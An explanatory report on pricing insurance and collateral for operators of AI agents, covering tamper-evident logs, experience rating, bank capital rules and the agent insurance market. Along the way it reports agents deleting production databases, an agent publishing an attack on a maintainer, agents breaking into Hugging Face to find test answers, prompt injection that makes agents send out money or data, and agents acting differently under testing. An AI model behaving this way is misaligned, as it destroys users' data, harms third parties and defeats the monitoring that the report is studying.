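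1. The provider of the agent registers a promise, which consists of a rule written as a program, the rule's settings and a fixed payout. A public blockchain stores digital fingerprints of the rule and settings, so the provider can't change them unnoticed.
2. The provider deposits a reserve that covers at least one payout.
3. While the agent works, software records each tool call, such as sending an email or changing a database, with its inputs and result. It also records any permission the user gave. After each record, the software signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. The log itself stays with the provider, because it may contain private data.
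4. A user who believes the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a bond, which discourages unfounded claims. The system sets aside the payout from the reserve.
5. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule on it.
6. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that sends no log, or an altered one, loses.

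Recording a session costs less than one cent in blockchain fees. The system detected 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained violations, but the rate varied greatly between the three sets of tests. When attackers planted instructions to make an agent send them money or private data, the system caught more than 90% of the successful attacks. In simulated customer service for airlines and shops, it caught only 18% of the violating runs. It is hard for a program to determine from an ordinary conversation whether a customer agreed to something. When the software recorded consent and similar facts in a structured form, detection in customer service rose to 60%, which raised the overall rate to 79.8%. The third set, which covered office tasks, had only eight violating runs, and the system caught three of them with or without the structured records.

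False positives rose slightly with the structured records, from 6.7% to 7.4% of the runs without a violation. In one case, the system flagged an email to a user's wife because her address was in the user's written instructions but not on the list of permitted recipients. Suppose an insurer ran the rules over every log to compile a conduct record, and 100 of an operator's 10,000 runs contained a violation. At the 7.4% rate, the insurer would correctly flag about 80 runs and wrongly flag about 733, so 90% of the incidents on the record would be false. The share should be lower for the system itself, because it checks only the sessions that users pay a bond to challenge.

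The design depends on honest logging. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly at every point where the agent can act, and that the agent can't tamper with the software or delegate work to another agent that lacks it. The verifier can usually detect when the provider changes the log later, but it can't check an action that was never logged, so a dishonest operator would interfere with the recording.

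Hua and colleagues also examined which of nine reported incidents a program could have caught. A rule requiring permission for destructive actions could have caught the Replit agent's deletion of a database. It would have worked less well for a coding agent that wiped a user's home directory with a mistyped command, because the rule can require approval of the exact command but can't determine which files it will delete. The program could not have caught an agent that published an article attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code, because deciding whether an article is defamatory takes judgment.

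Using these payouts as a conduct record would create further problems. Only people registered as part of a session can file a claim, so neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could have used the system. Users generally have 30 days from the end of a session to file, far less than the 83 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach. A payout also doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong, since a provider that loses its log must also pay. And a user can trick an agent into breaking a promise and collect the money. Hua and colleagues accept this because an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to manipulate it. An insurer would need to know the reason for each payout before counting it against the operator.

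### Developer, operator or user

A victim who is not the agent's customer may not know whose agent caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim has traces of the agent's actions but can't see which account was behind them, while the company hosting the model has logs for each account but can't see what the agent did outside. At Hugging Face, the two sides identified the source only when their separate investigations connected.

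To trace an agent to an account, Chocron and colleagues propose that an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plant a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an invented reference number in a support message. The authority then asks the model's host to search its logs for the marker within a short period, and a match identifies the account. If a malicious operator might filter out such strings, the authority can instead use features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject and layout. Detection was almost perfect in tests where the operator did not try to evade it. But the method works only while the agent is still active, and it fails for operators that run a model on their own computers.

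Finding the account doesn't settle how much of the incident belongs on the operator's record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent, and finds that current designs provide no way to settle this. In the case of the agent that wiped a supplier's order records, the fault is largely the developer's if the model ignored a clear instruction not to delete anything. If the retailer gave the agent deletion rights it didn't need, the retailer shares the blame. An employee who told the agent to clear the records may be responsible too. Hua and colleagues avoid the question by treating the developer and operator as a single provider.

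Investigators need evidence from several firms to establish whose record an incident belongs on. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that a report should state whether the agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity. Developers often can't supply all of this. The agreement behind New York's RAISE Act lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated firm has modified its model, according to the text quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

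A fault in a widely used model can cause incidents at hundreds of operators in the same week, and these incidents are weak evidence of how careful any one operator is. In the earlier example of careful and careless operators, an incident raised the chance that an operator was careless from 20% to about 56%. If a faulty model update gives every operator an additional 30% chance of an incident that year, an incident raises that chance only to about 23%, which would justify a premium increase of about 6% instead of almost 80%.

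The insurer needs to know when incidents share a cause. If the cause is a fault in the model, the insurer should spread the cost across the premiums of every operator using that model and record the fault against the developer. An operator's own record should still reflect how it responds. If two firms receive the same warning about a faulty model update, and one stops its agent within an hour while the other leaves it running for a week, the insurer has good reason to treat them differently.

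### Grading the harm

The simplest way to grade an incident is by the money lost, but this can make dangerous conduct look minor. In the Medicare breach, the agent found a way to make a government server carry out its instructions without a password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, so a grade based on loss would be very low, even though the incident was serious because of what the agent could have done next. An operator has more control over what its agent can do than over whether a break-in causes damage, so potential harm is probably the better guide to how careful the operator is, although it is much easier to dispute.

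Whichever measure an insurer chooses, operators will have an incentive to have incidents graded as less severe. Tompa (2012) found signs of this in Ontario's workplace insurance. Where experience rating was stronger, firms had fewer claims involving lost working time and more claims without it, and the total did not change. Some employers may have helped injured workers return sooner, while others may have relabelled the injuries. In British Columbia, the Institute for Work & Health estimated that between 4% and 12% of claims filed as involving no lost time may have involved some.

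A conduct record that counted only catastrophic incidents would be empty for almost every operator. California's law defines catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, and almost no operator will ever have an incident that large.

### Dividing by exposure

Insurers usually measure exposure by payroll for workplace injuries and often by miles for lorries. Agents have no obvious equivalent. Over a year, one operator might run an agent that handles small refunds in a minute each, while another runs an agent that takes half an hour to place each large order with a supplier.

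| | Refund agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Tasks | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Hours of operation | 33,333 | 25,000 |
| Money handled | $40 million | $500 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 200 |
| Incidents per 10,000 hours | 6 | 4 |
| Incidents per $100 million | 50 | 2 |

The purchasing agent has 20 times as many incidents per task as the refund agent, but a third fewer per hour and one twenty-fifth as many relative to the money it handles. If an insurer ranked these operators, whether it rewarded or penalized each one would depend largely on which measure it chose.

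Comparing operators only with others that do similar work removes much of this problem, because the tasks of refund agents, for example, are roughly alike. Each measure still has weaknesses. An operator can inflate its task count by splitting one job into ten. If a faster model does the same work in half the time with the same number of mistakes, the incident rate per hour doubles. Money handled suits agents that make payments but is useless for agents that write software.

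The operator also supplies most of these figures and gains from overstating them. An auditor can check a task count against the bills from the model's host, or money handled against bank statements, but will find it harder to check whether the activity carried real risk. An operator with a poor record could halve its incident rate by running its agent on a million trivial tasks, without making the agent any safer.

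## How past losses set the premium, and whether this prevents harm

An insurer that knows an operator's incident count and exposure must then judge how far the resulting incident rate reflects the operator's carefulness rather than luck. If the average is 10 incidents per million tasks, about 95% of operators will complete their first 5,000 tasks without one, including most of the careless operators. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, allow for luck by combining a customer's own record with the average for similar customers.

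### How much weight a record gets

Actuaries call the weight on the customer's own record its credibility, written Z, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{estimated rate} = Z \times \text{own rate} + (1 - Z) \times \text{class average}$$

In a standard formula that the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published in 1967, the customer's record gets a weight of Z = n/(n + k), where n is the customer's exposure over the look-back period and k is the exposure at which that weight is one half.

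The formula balances two kinds of error. An operator's own rate can be wrong because of luck, and the variance of that error is v/n, where v is the variance of the number of incidents in one unit of exposure. The class average can be wrong for a given operator because operators differ from one another, with variance a. The expected squared error of the mixture is Z²(v/n) + (1 − Z)²a, which is smallest when Z(v/n) = (1 − Z)a. Solving for Z gives Z = n/(n + v/a), so k is v/a. If incidents are mostly luck, or if the operators in a class are much alike, k is large and an insurer needs a long record before it should change an operator's premium much.

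Suppose refund agents average 10 incidents per million tasks, and operators' true rates vary around that with a standard deviation of 5. If incidents strike independently of each other, the variance of the count in a million tasks equals its mean, so v is 10, a is 25 and k is 0.4 million tasks. Two operators that have both done twice as badly as average then get very different treatment:

| | Small operator | Large operator |
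|---|---|---|
| Tasks over three years | 100,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Incidents | 2 | 72 |
| Own rate per million tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Credibility | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Estimated rate per million tasks | 12 | 19 |
| Premium relative to the class average | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The small operator would have expected one incident and had two, which happens to many careful firms. The large operator would have expected 36 and had 72, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

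Credibility also determines how strong the incentive to prevent losses is. An extra incident costing $500 would add $100 to the small operator's premiums over the three years it stayed on the record, and $450 to the large operator's. In general, an operator whose activity is steady pays back a share Z of each loss through its premiums. If the insurer chooses Z purely to predict losses, small operators have the weakest incentive to prevent them, and they are also the most likely to be judgment-proof. The insurer could strengthen the incentive by raising their credibility, but their premiums would then depend mostly on luck. At full credibility, the small operator would pay nothing after three clean years and double the average after two incidents.

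### The American workers' compensation formula

The largest experience rating scheme in the United States covers workplace injuries. The National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) calculates the factors for most states. NCCI's *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020) reports 740,000 qualifying employers in 2019 and 1.2 million factors calculated a year. Employers can't opt out once their premiums pass a threshold, which might be an average of $6,000 a year.

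NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, in its 2021 edition, sets out the terms of the formula:

- Expected losses (E) are what an average employer with the same payroll and the same kinds of work would lose. If a class of work has a rate of $3.50 per $100 of payroll, a payroll of $250,000 gives $8,750.
- Primary losses are the first part of each claim, up to a split point that was $18,000 in most states.
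- Excess losses are the rest of each claim, up to a state limit. Under a limit of $250,000, a $500,000 claim counts as $18,000 of primary loss and $232,000 of excess loss, and the remainder drops out.
- The weighting value (W) is the fraction of excess losses that counts. It rises with the size of the employer.
- The ballast (B) is an amount added to both the actual and the expected side, so that a single claim can't move the result too far. It also rises with the employer's size.

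Writing $A_p$ and $A_e$ for actual primary and excess losses, and $E_e$ for expected excess losses, the experience modification factor is

$$\text{factor} = \frac{A_p + W A_e + (1 - W) E_e + B}{E + B}$$

NCCI's example employer has expected losses of $176,190, of which $120,018 is excess, a weighting value of 0.14 and ballast of $47,400. Its actual losses were $68,584 primary and $31,985 excess. The numerator adds the actual primary losses, 14% of the actual excess losses ($4,478), 86% of the expected excess losses ($103,215) and the ballast, for a total of $223,677. The denominator adds the expected losses and the ballast, for a total of $223,590, so the factor is 1.00.

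This employer got no discount even though its total losses were 43% below what NCCI expected. Its primary losses were 22% above expectation, which indicates more accidents than usual, and this offset the benefit of its luck in having so few expensive ones.

NCCI compares one employer that has a single $50,000 claim with another that has ten claims of $5,000, and concludes that the second should expect higher costs in future. Any of the ten accidents could have been far worse in slightly different circumstances. Putting such records through the formula, with the example employer's expected losses, gives:

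| Claims over three years | Total losses | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One of $50,000 | $50,000 | 0.77 |
| Ten of $5,000 | $50,000 | 0.90 |
| Two of $50,000 | $100,000 | 0.87 |
| Twenty of $5,000 | $100,000 | 1.12 |

An employer with ten small claims can get a worse factor than one with two large claims, even if its total losses were half as big. Washington State runs its own scheme but follows the same logic. The Washington Administrative Code cites actuarial studies in which the excess part of a claim predicted future experience less well than the rest.

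The formula gives employers a strong reason to prevent small injuries (or to hide them) and a much weaker one to prevent disasters. The example employer's standard premium is about $82,000 a year. One more $5,000 claim raises its factor by 0.022, which costs it about $5,500 over the three years the claim counts, slightly more than the claim itself. A $500,000 claim raises the factor by 0.23 and costs the employer about $56,000, or 11% of the loss. Most states reduce the temptation to hide injuries by counting only 30% of any claim that involved medical bills but no lost wages, which cuts the cost of a $5,000 claim of that kind to about $1,700.

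### Bonus-malus scales for drivers

Motor insurers in much of Europe use a simpler system called a bonus-malus scale. In France, each driver's premium is the standard premium multiplied by a coefficient that starts at 1. A year without an at-fault accident multiplies the coefficient by 0.95, and each at-fault accident multiplies it by 1.25. It cannot fall below 0.5 or rise above 3.5. After two clean years in a row, any coefficient still above 1 drops to 1, so a new driver who has one accident needs three clean years to get below 1.

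The scale ignores how much damage an accident did, which is the most extreme form of the preference for frequency over severity. Each accident also adds more to the premium than the last. On a standard premium of €600, a first accident adds €150 a year, and a second soon afterwards adds nearly €190.

Drivers can understand such a scale without an actuary, which matters if the aim is to influence them. But it works only because most people drive similar amounts. An operator of refund agents that started at 1 would reach the maximum after six incidents, and the large operator above had 72. An insurer would need a separate scale for each size of operator, or would have to count incidents per million tasks, and it would then be using most of the American formula.

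### Fewer accidents or fewer claims

Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012), in *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*, distinguish how experience rating motivates employers and workers from how it affects health and safety. This matters because employers can reduce their premiums without making anyone safer. They can contest claims, press injured people to return to work early or discourage them from claiming, and some move their payroll into a new company with a clean record.

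Most reviews have had to rely on claims data. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007), by Tompa and colleagues, graded the evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. It found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, strong evidence that fines and citations imposed on a firm do so, and limited or mixed evidence for inspections themselves. A premium increase comes long after the event and is combined with everything else that affects the price of insurance, so it is unlikely to work better than a fine.

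In 2004, Ontario sharply increased the degree of experience rating for all firms. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007 and looked at seven measures of health and safety. Because the change affected every firm, they had no unaffected comparison group and relied on differences in how strongly each firm's premium responded to its claims. They found that lost-time claims fell while other claims rose by as much, a pattern that is hard to explain by prevention alone. Canadian HR Reporter's *Premiums may encourage employers to focus on post-injury events, not prevention* interpreted the institute's research as a sign that experience rating might even be detrimental to prevention.

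The economists Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins studied Ontario's earlier introduction of experience rating in forestry and construction, in the 1980s, and found that fatality rates fell. This is better evidence of prevention than a fall in lost-time claims, because deaths are much harder to relabel. However, both industries were unusually dangerous, and their employers had a lot of room to improve.

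Another difficulty in research on drivers is that those who have had an accident are more likely to have another, because some people drive worse than others. An insurer can therefore learn about a driver's risk from past accidents, but the same pattern can hide any incentive effect that pushes the other way. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, found a way to separate the two effects. Under a scale like the French one, an accident makes the next accident more expensive, so if drivers respond to money, a given driver should be less likely to claim after an accident than before it. The researchers test for that drop within each driver's history, after allowing for fixed differences between drivers.

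They found no such drop in French car insurance. Insurers could tell from the records which drivers were risky, but there was no sign that the threat of a higher premium made anyone drive better. French data from 1995 to 1997 later showed a response among drivers who had held a licence for less than 15 years, but none among more experienced drivers.

In 2011 Georges Dionne and colleagues reported a clearer effect from Quebec. In December 1992 the province's public insurer began to base premiums on demerit points, which drivers get for offences such as speeding. Traffic violations fell by about 15%. Police record these violations, so drivers can't keep them off their record by quietly paying for them, and the fall must reflect either safer driving or less driving. Most of the 28% fall in liability claims that Li and Zheng found in China also reflects one or the other.

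These studies suggest that experience rating prevents some harm, but less than a fall in claims implies. The most convincing results come from events recorded by someone other than the policyholder.

### Why old losses are a poor guide to agents

American timetables would be far too slow for agents. NCCI leaves out the current policy year, because insurers need time to value claims, and uses roughly the three years before it. On that schedule, a factor taking effect on 1 January 2027 would draw on policies that began in January 2023, 2024 and 2025. It would exclude every incident of 2026 and penalise operators for mistakes by models they replaced long ago.

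*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of task an agent can complete unaided has been doubling about every four months. Over a three-year look-back period, that is nine doublings, or a factor of 512. By the end of that period, an operator's agents are doing work that its earlier agents couldn't have attempted, and they can presumably fail in new ways.

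An insurer could respond by counting only the most recent four months. In the earlier example, with tasks spread evenly over the three years, this cuts the large operator's credibility from 0.9 to 0.5 and the small operator's from 0.2 to less than 0.03. The small operator's premium would then be almost entirely the class average, so its record would give it almost no incentive.

The class average also goes out of date. Trout and colleagues built rough indices of AI incidents and AI use, and estimated that from 2023 to 2025 incidents doubled each year while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, and an insurer that applied the 2023 rate to 2025 would have overestimated the number of incidents fivefold. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive,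 so an old average could overstate how often incidents happen and understate their severity.

Some of an operator's record remains relevant after it changes models. If a retailer gave its agent unnecessary deletion rights, a better model may delete the wrong records less often, but the retailer is still careless about permissions. An insurer could keep full weight on incidents caused by the operator's own settings and supervision, and reduce the weight on incidents caused by a model the operator has since replaced. To do this, the insurer would have to determine the cause of each incident, which is expensive for small ones.

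Experience rating is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose one operator in 1,000 suffers a $100 million loss each year, and operators' true risks vary with a standard deviation as large as that average. Then k is 1,000 years, so three years of records have a credibility of 0.3%, and three clean years earn a discount of 0.3%, too small to notice. After a catastrophe, the premium roughly doubles from $100,000 a year to $200,000, so over three years the operator pays back about $300,000 of the $100 million loss in extra premiums.

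### Near misses, tests and controls

One answer is to rate operators on events that are more common than harm, such as near misses. Suppose refund agents attempt 50 wrong refunds that a check stops for every one that reaches a customer, and that operators' near-miss rates vary as much, proportionally, as their incident rates. Then k falls from 400,000 tasks to 8,000, and the small operator's credibility rises from 0.2 to 0.93. An insurer could learn about that operator in weeks instead of years.

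Near misses help set the premium only if they predict harm. An operator with excellent checks may catch and log more of them than a careless one, and so look riskier. Operators would also stop logging near misses if each one raised the premium. Quebec's scheme avoided this because the police recorded the violations. For agents, the insurer would need to count near misses from logs that the operator can't edit.

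Trout and colleagues would put more weight on testing the agent that the operator runs now. Their schematic formula is

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The first three terms give the expected loss. The others adjust it for the design of the system and its safeguards, the operator's industry, and the chance that many customers will suffer losses at once. For an operator with 2 million refund tasks a year, 10 incidents per million tasks and a loss of $500 per incident, the expected loss is $10,000. Multiplying that by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.1 for the industry and 1.25 for the chance of simultaneous losses gives $11,000. If the insurer's margin is 20% of the premium, the premium is $13,750.

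Insurers can set a premium without using past losses. They can estimate the probability of a loss by running the agent through simulated tasks, and its severity by red teaming, in which specialists try to make the system fail as badly as they can. Both methods measure the current version of the agent, and both distinguish between operators that use the same model with different safeguards.

Rare failures take a lot of testing to measure, though. If an agent makes no wrong refunds in 10,000 simulated tasks, its true rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as 300 per million, which is 30 times the class average. Seeing ten failures from an average agent would take about a million simulated tasks. Testing on that scale is more practical for software than for a building site, provided that the simulated tasks resemble the real ones and the agent doesn't behave differently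 when tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, which is a reason not to rely on test scores alone.

Insurers can also base premiums directly on an operator's controls. Trout and colleagues give the example of the "rule of two", under which an agent may have at most two of three powers: processing untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, find confidential records and send them out. An auditor can check the agent's access settings to see whether the operator follows the rule, without waiting for a loss.

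Older industries provide some support for this approach. Nuclear insurers have long adjusted premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. American malpractice insurers gave anaesthetists discounts of 15–25% for adopting practices drawn from a pooled study of claims. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many people credit the claims study with much of that improvement, but better monitoring equipment and drugs arrived in the same years, so it is unclear how much the discounts contributed.

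Premiums work best when they reflect both an operator's controls and its past losses. A discount for a safeguard gives operators a reason to install it, and the loss record shows whether it helped. If certified operators have as many incidents per task as uncertified ones, the insurer should stop giving the discount.

### What insurers offer operators in 2026

Most operators don't get cover this way today. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI. These policies include cyber insurance, general liability, directors' liability and professional cover for technology firms. An insurer that hasn't asked whether a customer runs agents can't set a premium that reflects how well the customer runs them.

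Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have applied to state regulators to exclude AI claims from their ordinary corporate liability policies. Berkley's wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could apply to almost anything a modern firm does. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that a standard form published in January 2026 also lets insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The broker Willis found that, over the previous year, professional liability insurers had gone from not mentioning AI in their policies to adding either explicit terms on it or absolute exclusions.

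Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to redraft their policies instead. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. QBE treats AI as amplifying existing risks, so it will pay if an agent causes a conventional cyber incident. But many policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent that a firm has told to fix vulnerabilities might exploit one, move through the firm's systems and expose private data, all with access that the firm gave it. Such an incident would involve no attacker, and possibly no unauthorised access at the start.

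In April 2026 a coding agent deleted production databases at the software company PocketOS, though no one intended harm. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) opens with this case. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber loss. Others are considering exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many customers at once. Their concern is reasonable, because three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses access through APIs. An operator's policy might therefore not cover failures of the model its agent runs on.

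Specialist cover is growing from a small base. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies against particular AI risks, such as a model performing worse than promised or giving false information, and CFC has added explicit AI wording to several of its ordinary policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with certification. Fortune (2025) described AIUC's plan to publish a safety standard, have independent auditors try to make each agent fail, and price cover by how safe the agent proves to be. Trout and several people who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* work at AIUC, which would profit if insurers adopted the approach the report recommends. People from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed to the report.

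Insurers in this market can base prices on an operator's safeguards, but experience rating in the American sense isn't yet possible because systematic claim histories don't exist. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) had to invent plausible loss sizes for its model of agent insurance for the same reason. An underwriter may well ask about past incidents and charge more for a bad record, but that is a judgment about one customer, and the operator can't work out beforehand how much the next incident will raise its premium.

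### Whether insurers can take the place of regulators

Scholars have argued for years over whether insurers make their customers safer, and some good historical evidence suggests they do. The Institute for Law & AI cites fire insurers in 18th-century Philadelphia that encouraged building in brick, and car insurers that paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Insurers do this because safer customers make fewer claims.

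In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (August 2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff gave reasons to doubt that insurance would make AI safer. They drew on cybersecurity, where firms have been able to buy insurance for decades but are still easy to hack. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had earlier described several ways insurers fail as regulators. Insurers underprice risks to win customers and don't coordinate with each other, and some steer customers towards box-ticking or towards hiding information that could be used against them in court.

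Cyber insurance also shows how competition can undermine careful pricing. If one insurer demands an audit and another accepts a questionnaire, a customer in a hurry will choose the questionnaire. Trout and colleagues concede that customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, because they misunderstand the questions or lie, and that a questionnaire describes a firm on only one day of the year. An operator of agents may change its models and permissions several times before its policy is up for renewal.

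Trout accepts many of these failures and asks when insurers avoid them. Liability alone can leave firms too careless because of factors such as a lack of assets, races for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. Insurers could correct for each of these, but whether they do depends partly on whether competition lets them use tools such as deductibles and refusing to pay when a customer has broken the policy's terms.

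Trout proposes requiring the companies developing the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophes through a single specialist insurer, preferably one they own jointly. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut its prices or standards. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since all would pay for one member's disaster. The rules would forbid a developer from insuring only with a company that it alone owns. Trout thinks a broad, shallow mandate covering ordinary losses would do less good.

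The argument is plausible, but it applies least to the risks that experience rating handles best. Trout finds much less potential for insurance to reduce small losses and losses to a firm's own customers, because customers already punish a firm whose product harms them. Those losses are also the ones frequent enough to give an operator a credible record. For catastrophes, where Trout expects insurance to help most, past losses are almost useless for setting premiums and the insurer has to rely on inspections. So a good argument for regulation by insurance doesn't necessarily support premiums that rise after incidents. The case for such premiums is strongest when losses are frequent enough to produce a credible record and fall on outsiders who can't take their business elsewhere.

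The sceptics' case looks stronger for operators than for developers. A handful of developers could share an insurer that sends engineers to inspect them, much as nuclear plants do. There are far too many operators for that, and most will buy cheap cover from competing insurers. Trout and colleagues hope that automated testing, and usage data from model suppliers, will make close supervision affordable for small customers too. Operators would have to agree to share the data, and nobody has yet shown that this kind of monitoring reduces losses from agents.

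In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes four measures for the US government to help the market develop: an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a working group of state insurance regulators, licensed bodies to verify AI systems, and a federal backstop, introduced in stages, that would absorb part of the largest losses.

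The database and the verifiers would supply much of what experience rating now lacks. With enough incidents from enough operators, actuaries could estimate class averages and how much operators really differ, both of which they need to calculate k. To be of much use for pricing, the database would have to record exposure as well as incidents and identify operators consistently. The backstop is riskier because, although it might persuade insurers to stop excluding AI, a firm that expects the government to pay for its worst losses has less reason to prevent them. Charging for the backstop based on each operator's controls would preserve some of that incentive, whereas charging based on past catastrophes would come too late.

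## Collateral that rises with risk and past losses

An operator whose agents do no harm gets its collateral back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime, whereas it never gets back an insurance premium. It can deposit its own cash or pay a surety to guarantee the sum, and the terms of either can depend on its record. Sureties adjust their terms by judgment. International rules on bank capital include a formula that automatically adjusts a bank's required capital for its past losses, though several large jurisdictions have chosen not to apply it.

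### How a surety bond works

A surety bond has three parties. The principal is the firm that owes a duty, such as finishing a bridge. The obligee is the customer or government to which it owes the duty. The surety guarantees that duty up to a maximum called the penal sum. Despite that name, the surety usually pays only the obligee's actual loss, so an obligee that loses $300,000 under a $1 million bond receives $300,000.

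Before signing, the surety's underwriter judges whether the firm is likely to do what it promised, and whether it could repay the surety if it didn't. For a builder, that means reading several years of accounts, reviewing its cash and credit, checking whether earlier jobs finished on time and at a profit, and talking to former customers. Past claims matter a great deal. For an operator of agents, the underwriter would presumably also want its incident record, a list of what its agents can access, and an estimate of the largest loss one of them could cause.

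The firm then signs an indemnity agreement, promising to repay whatever the surety pays out, plus the cost of investigating the claim. The owners of a small firm usually have to sign personally. This removes much of the protection they get from incorporating, and they can't shed the debt by starting a new company. The agreement usually also lets the surety demand cash as soon as it expects a claim.

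When the obligee makes a claim, the surety investigates and can raise any defence the firm could have. If the claim is valid, the surety may pay the obligee, lend the firm money to finish the job, or hire another firm to finish it. The surety then bills the original firm and its owners. That firm's next bond will be harder to get, even from another surety, which will ask about the claim. Its own surety may agree to bond only smaller jobs.

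An insurer, by contrast, bears the loss and recovers only what it can add to later premiums. It expects a certain number of claims and charges enough to cover them. A surety aims for almost no losses, so much of its premium (often 1–3% of the penal sum for a builder) pays for underwriting and the use of its credit.

An owner's signature on the indemnity can give a small firm much more reason to be careful. Take the earlier operator with $500,000 in assets, whose agent has a 3% chance each year of destroying $2 million worth of records, or 1% if the operator spends $25,000 on review. Suppose a surety bonds the full $2 million, and the owner, who has $700,000 in personal assets, signs the indemnity. The firm and owner together now have $1.2 million to lose, so review saves them $24,000 a year on average. A premium discount of just over $1,000 makes review worthwhile for them, and the surety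 can afford that because review saves it $16,000. Without the owner's signature, review would save the firm only $10,000, and the surety would have to offer a discount of more than $15,000.

A firm's promise to repay its surety is worth little once the firm is bankrupt. Texas requires oil and gas producers to post bonds that pay out in that situation, and Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, describes them as insurance contracts. An operator's bond would work similarly if it paid out only after the operator had closed. The surety would then have to rely on the premium and on choosing its customers well.

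### Bank capital and past losses

Banks lose money through fraud, mistakes, system failures, lawsuits and fines. Regulators call these operational losses and require each bank to have a minimum amount of capital, meaning money from its shareholders, to absorb them. The bank can still use this money, unlike a deposit posted as collateral, but it has to fund that much of its business from shareholders instead of borrowing.

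The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of an international standard for bank regulators, starts from a charge based on size, the business indicator component (BIC). This is 12% of the first €1 billion of an indicator built from the bank's accounts, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. For all but the smallest banks, regulators then multiply the charge by a number that depends on past losses:

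$$\text{multiplier} = \ln\left(e - 1 + \left(\frac{LC}{BIC}\right)^{0.8}\right)$$

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The constant e − 1 makes the multiplier exactly 1 when LC equals BIC. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of €270 million, which gives:

| Average annual losses | LC/BIC | Multiplier | Required capital |
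|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €18 million | 1 | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | 2 | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €72 million | 4 | 1.56 | €421 million |

The Basel Committee's examples of operational losses include misconduct such as aggressive sales, breaches of privacy, market manipulation and money laundering. A bank includes a legal loss in the calculation no later than when it sets aside money for it, which can be well before a court decides the case.

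Suppose the bank in the second row pays a €100 million fine. Its average annual losses rise by €10 million for the next ten years, and its required capital rises by about €39 million. If shareholders' money costs the bank 5% a year more than borrowing, the extra cost is about €2 million a year, or €20 million over the decade. A second fine of the same size would add only about €32 million of capital, because the logarithm makes required capital rise more slowly as losses grow. Under the French scale for drivers, a second accident adds more to the premium than the first.

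Two details of the rule would be useful for operators of agents. A bank whose loss records fail the quality standards can't have a multiplier below 1, so it gets no credit for a low total that may only reflect unrecorded losses. A bank can also ask its supervisor to exclude an old loss, but it must show that the cause couldn't recur elsewhere in its business. An operator that had replaced a faulty agent could make a similar case.

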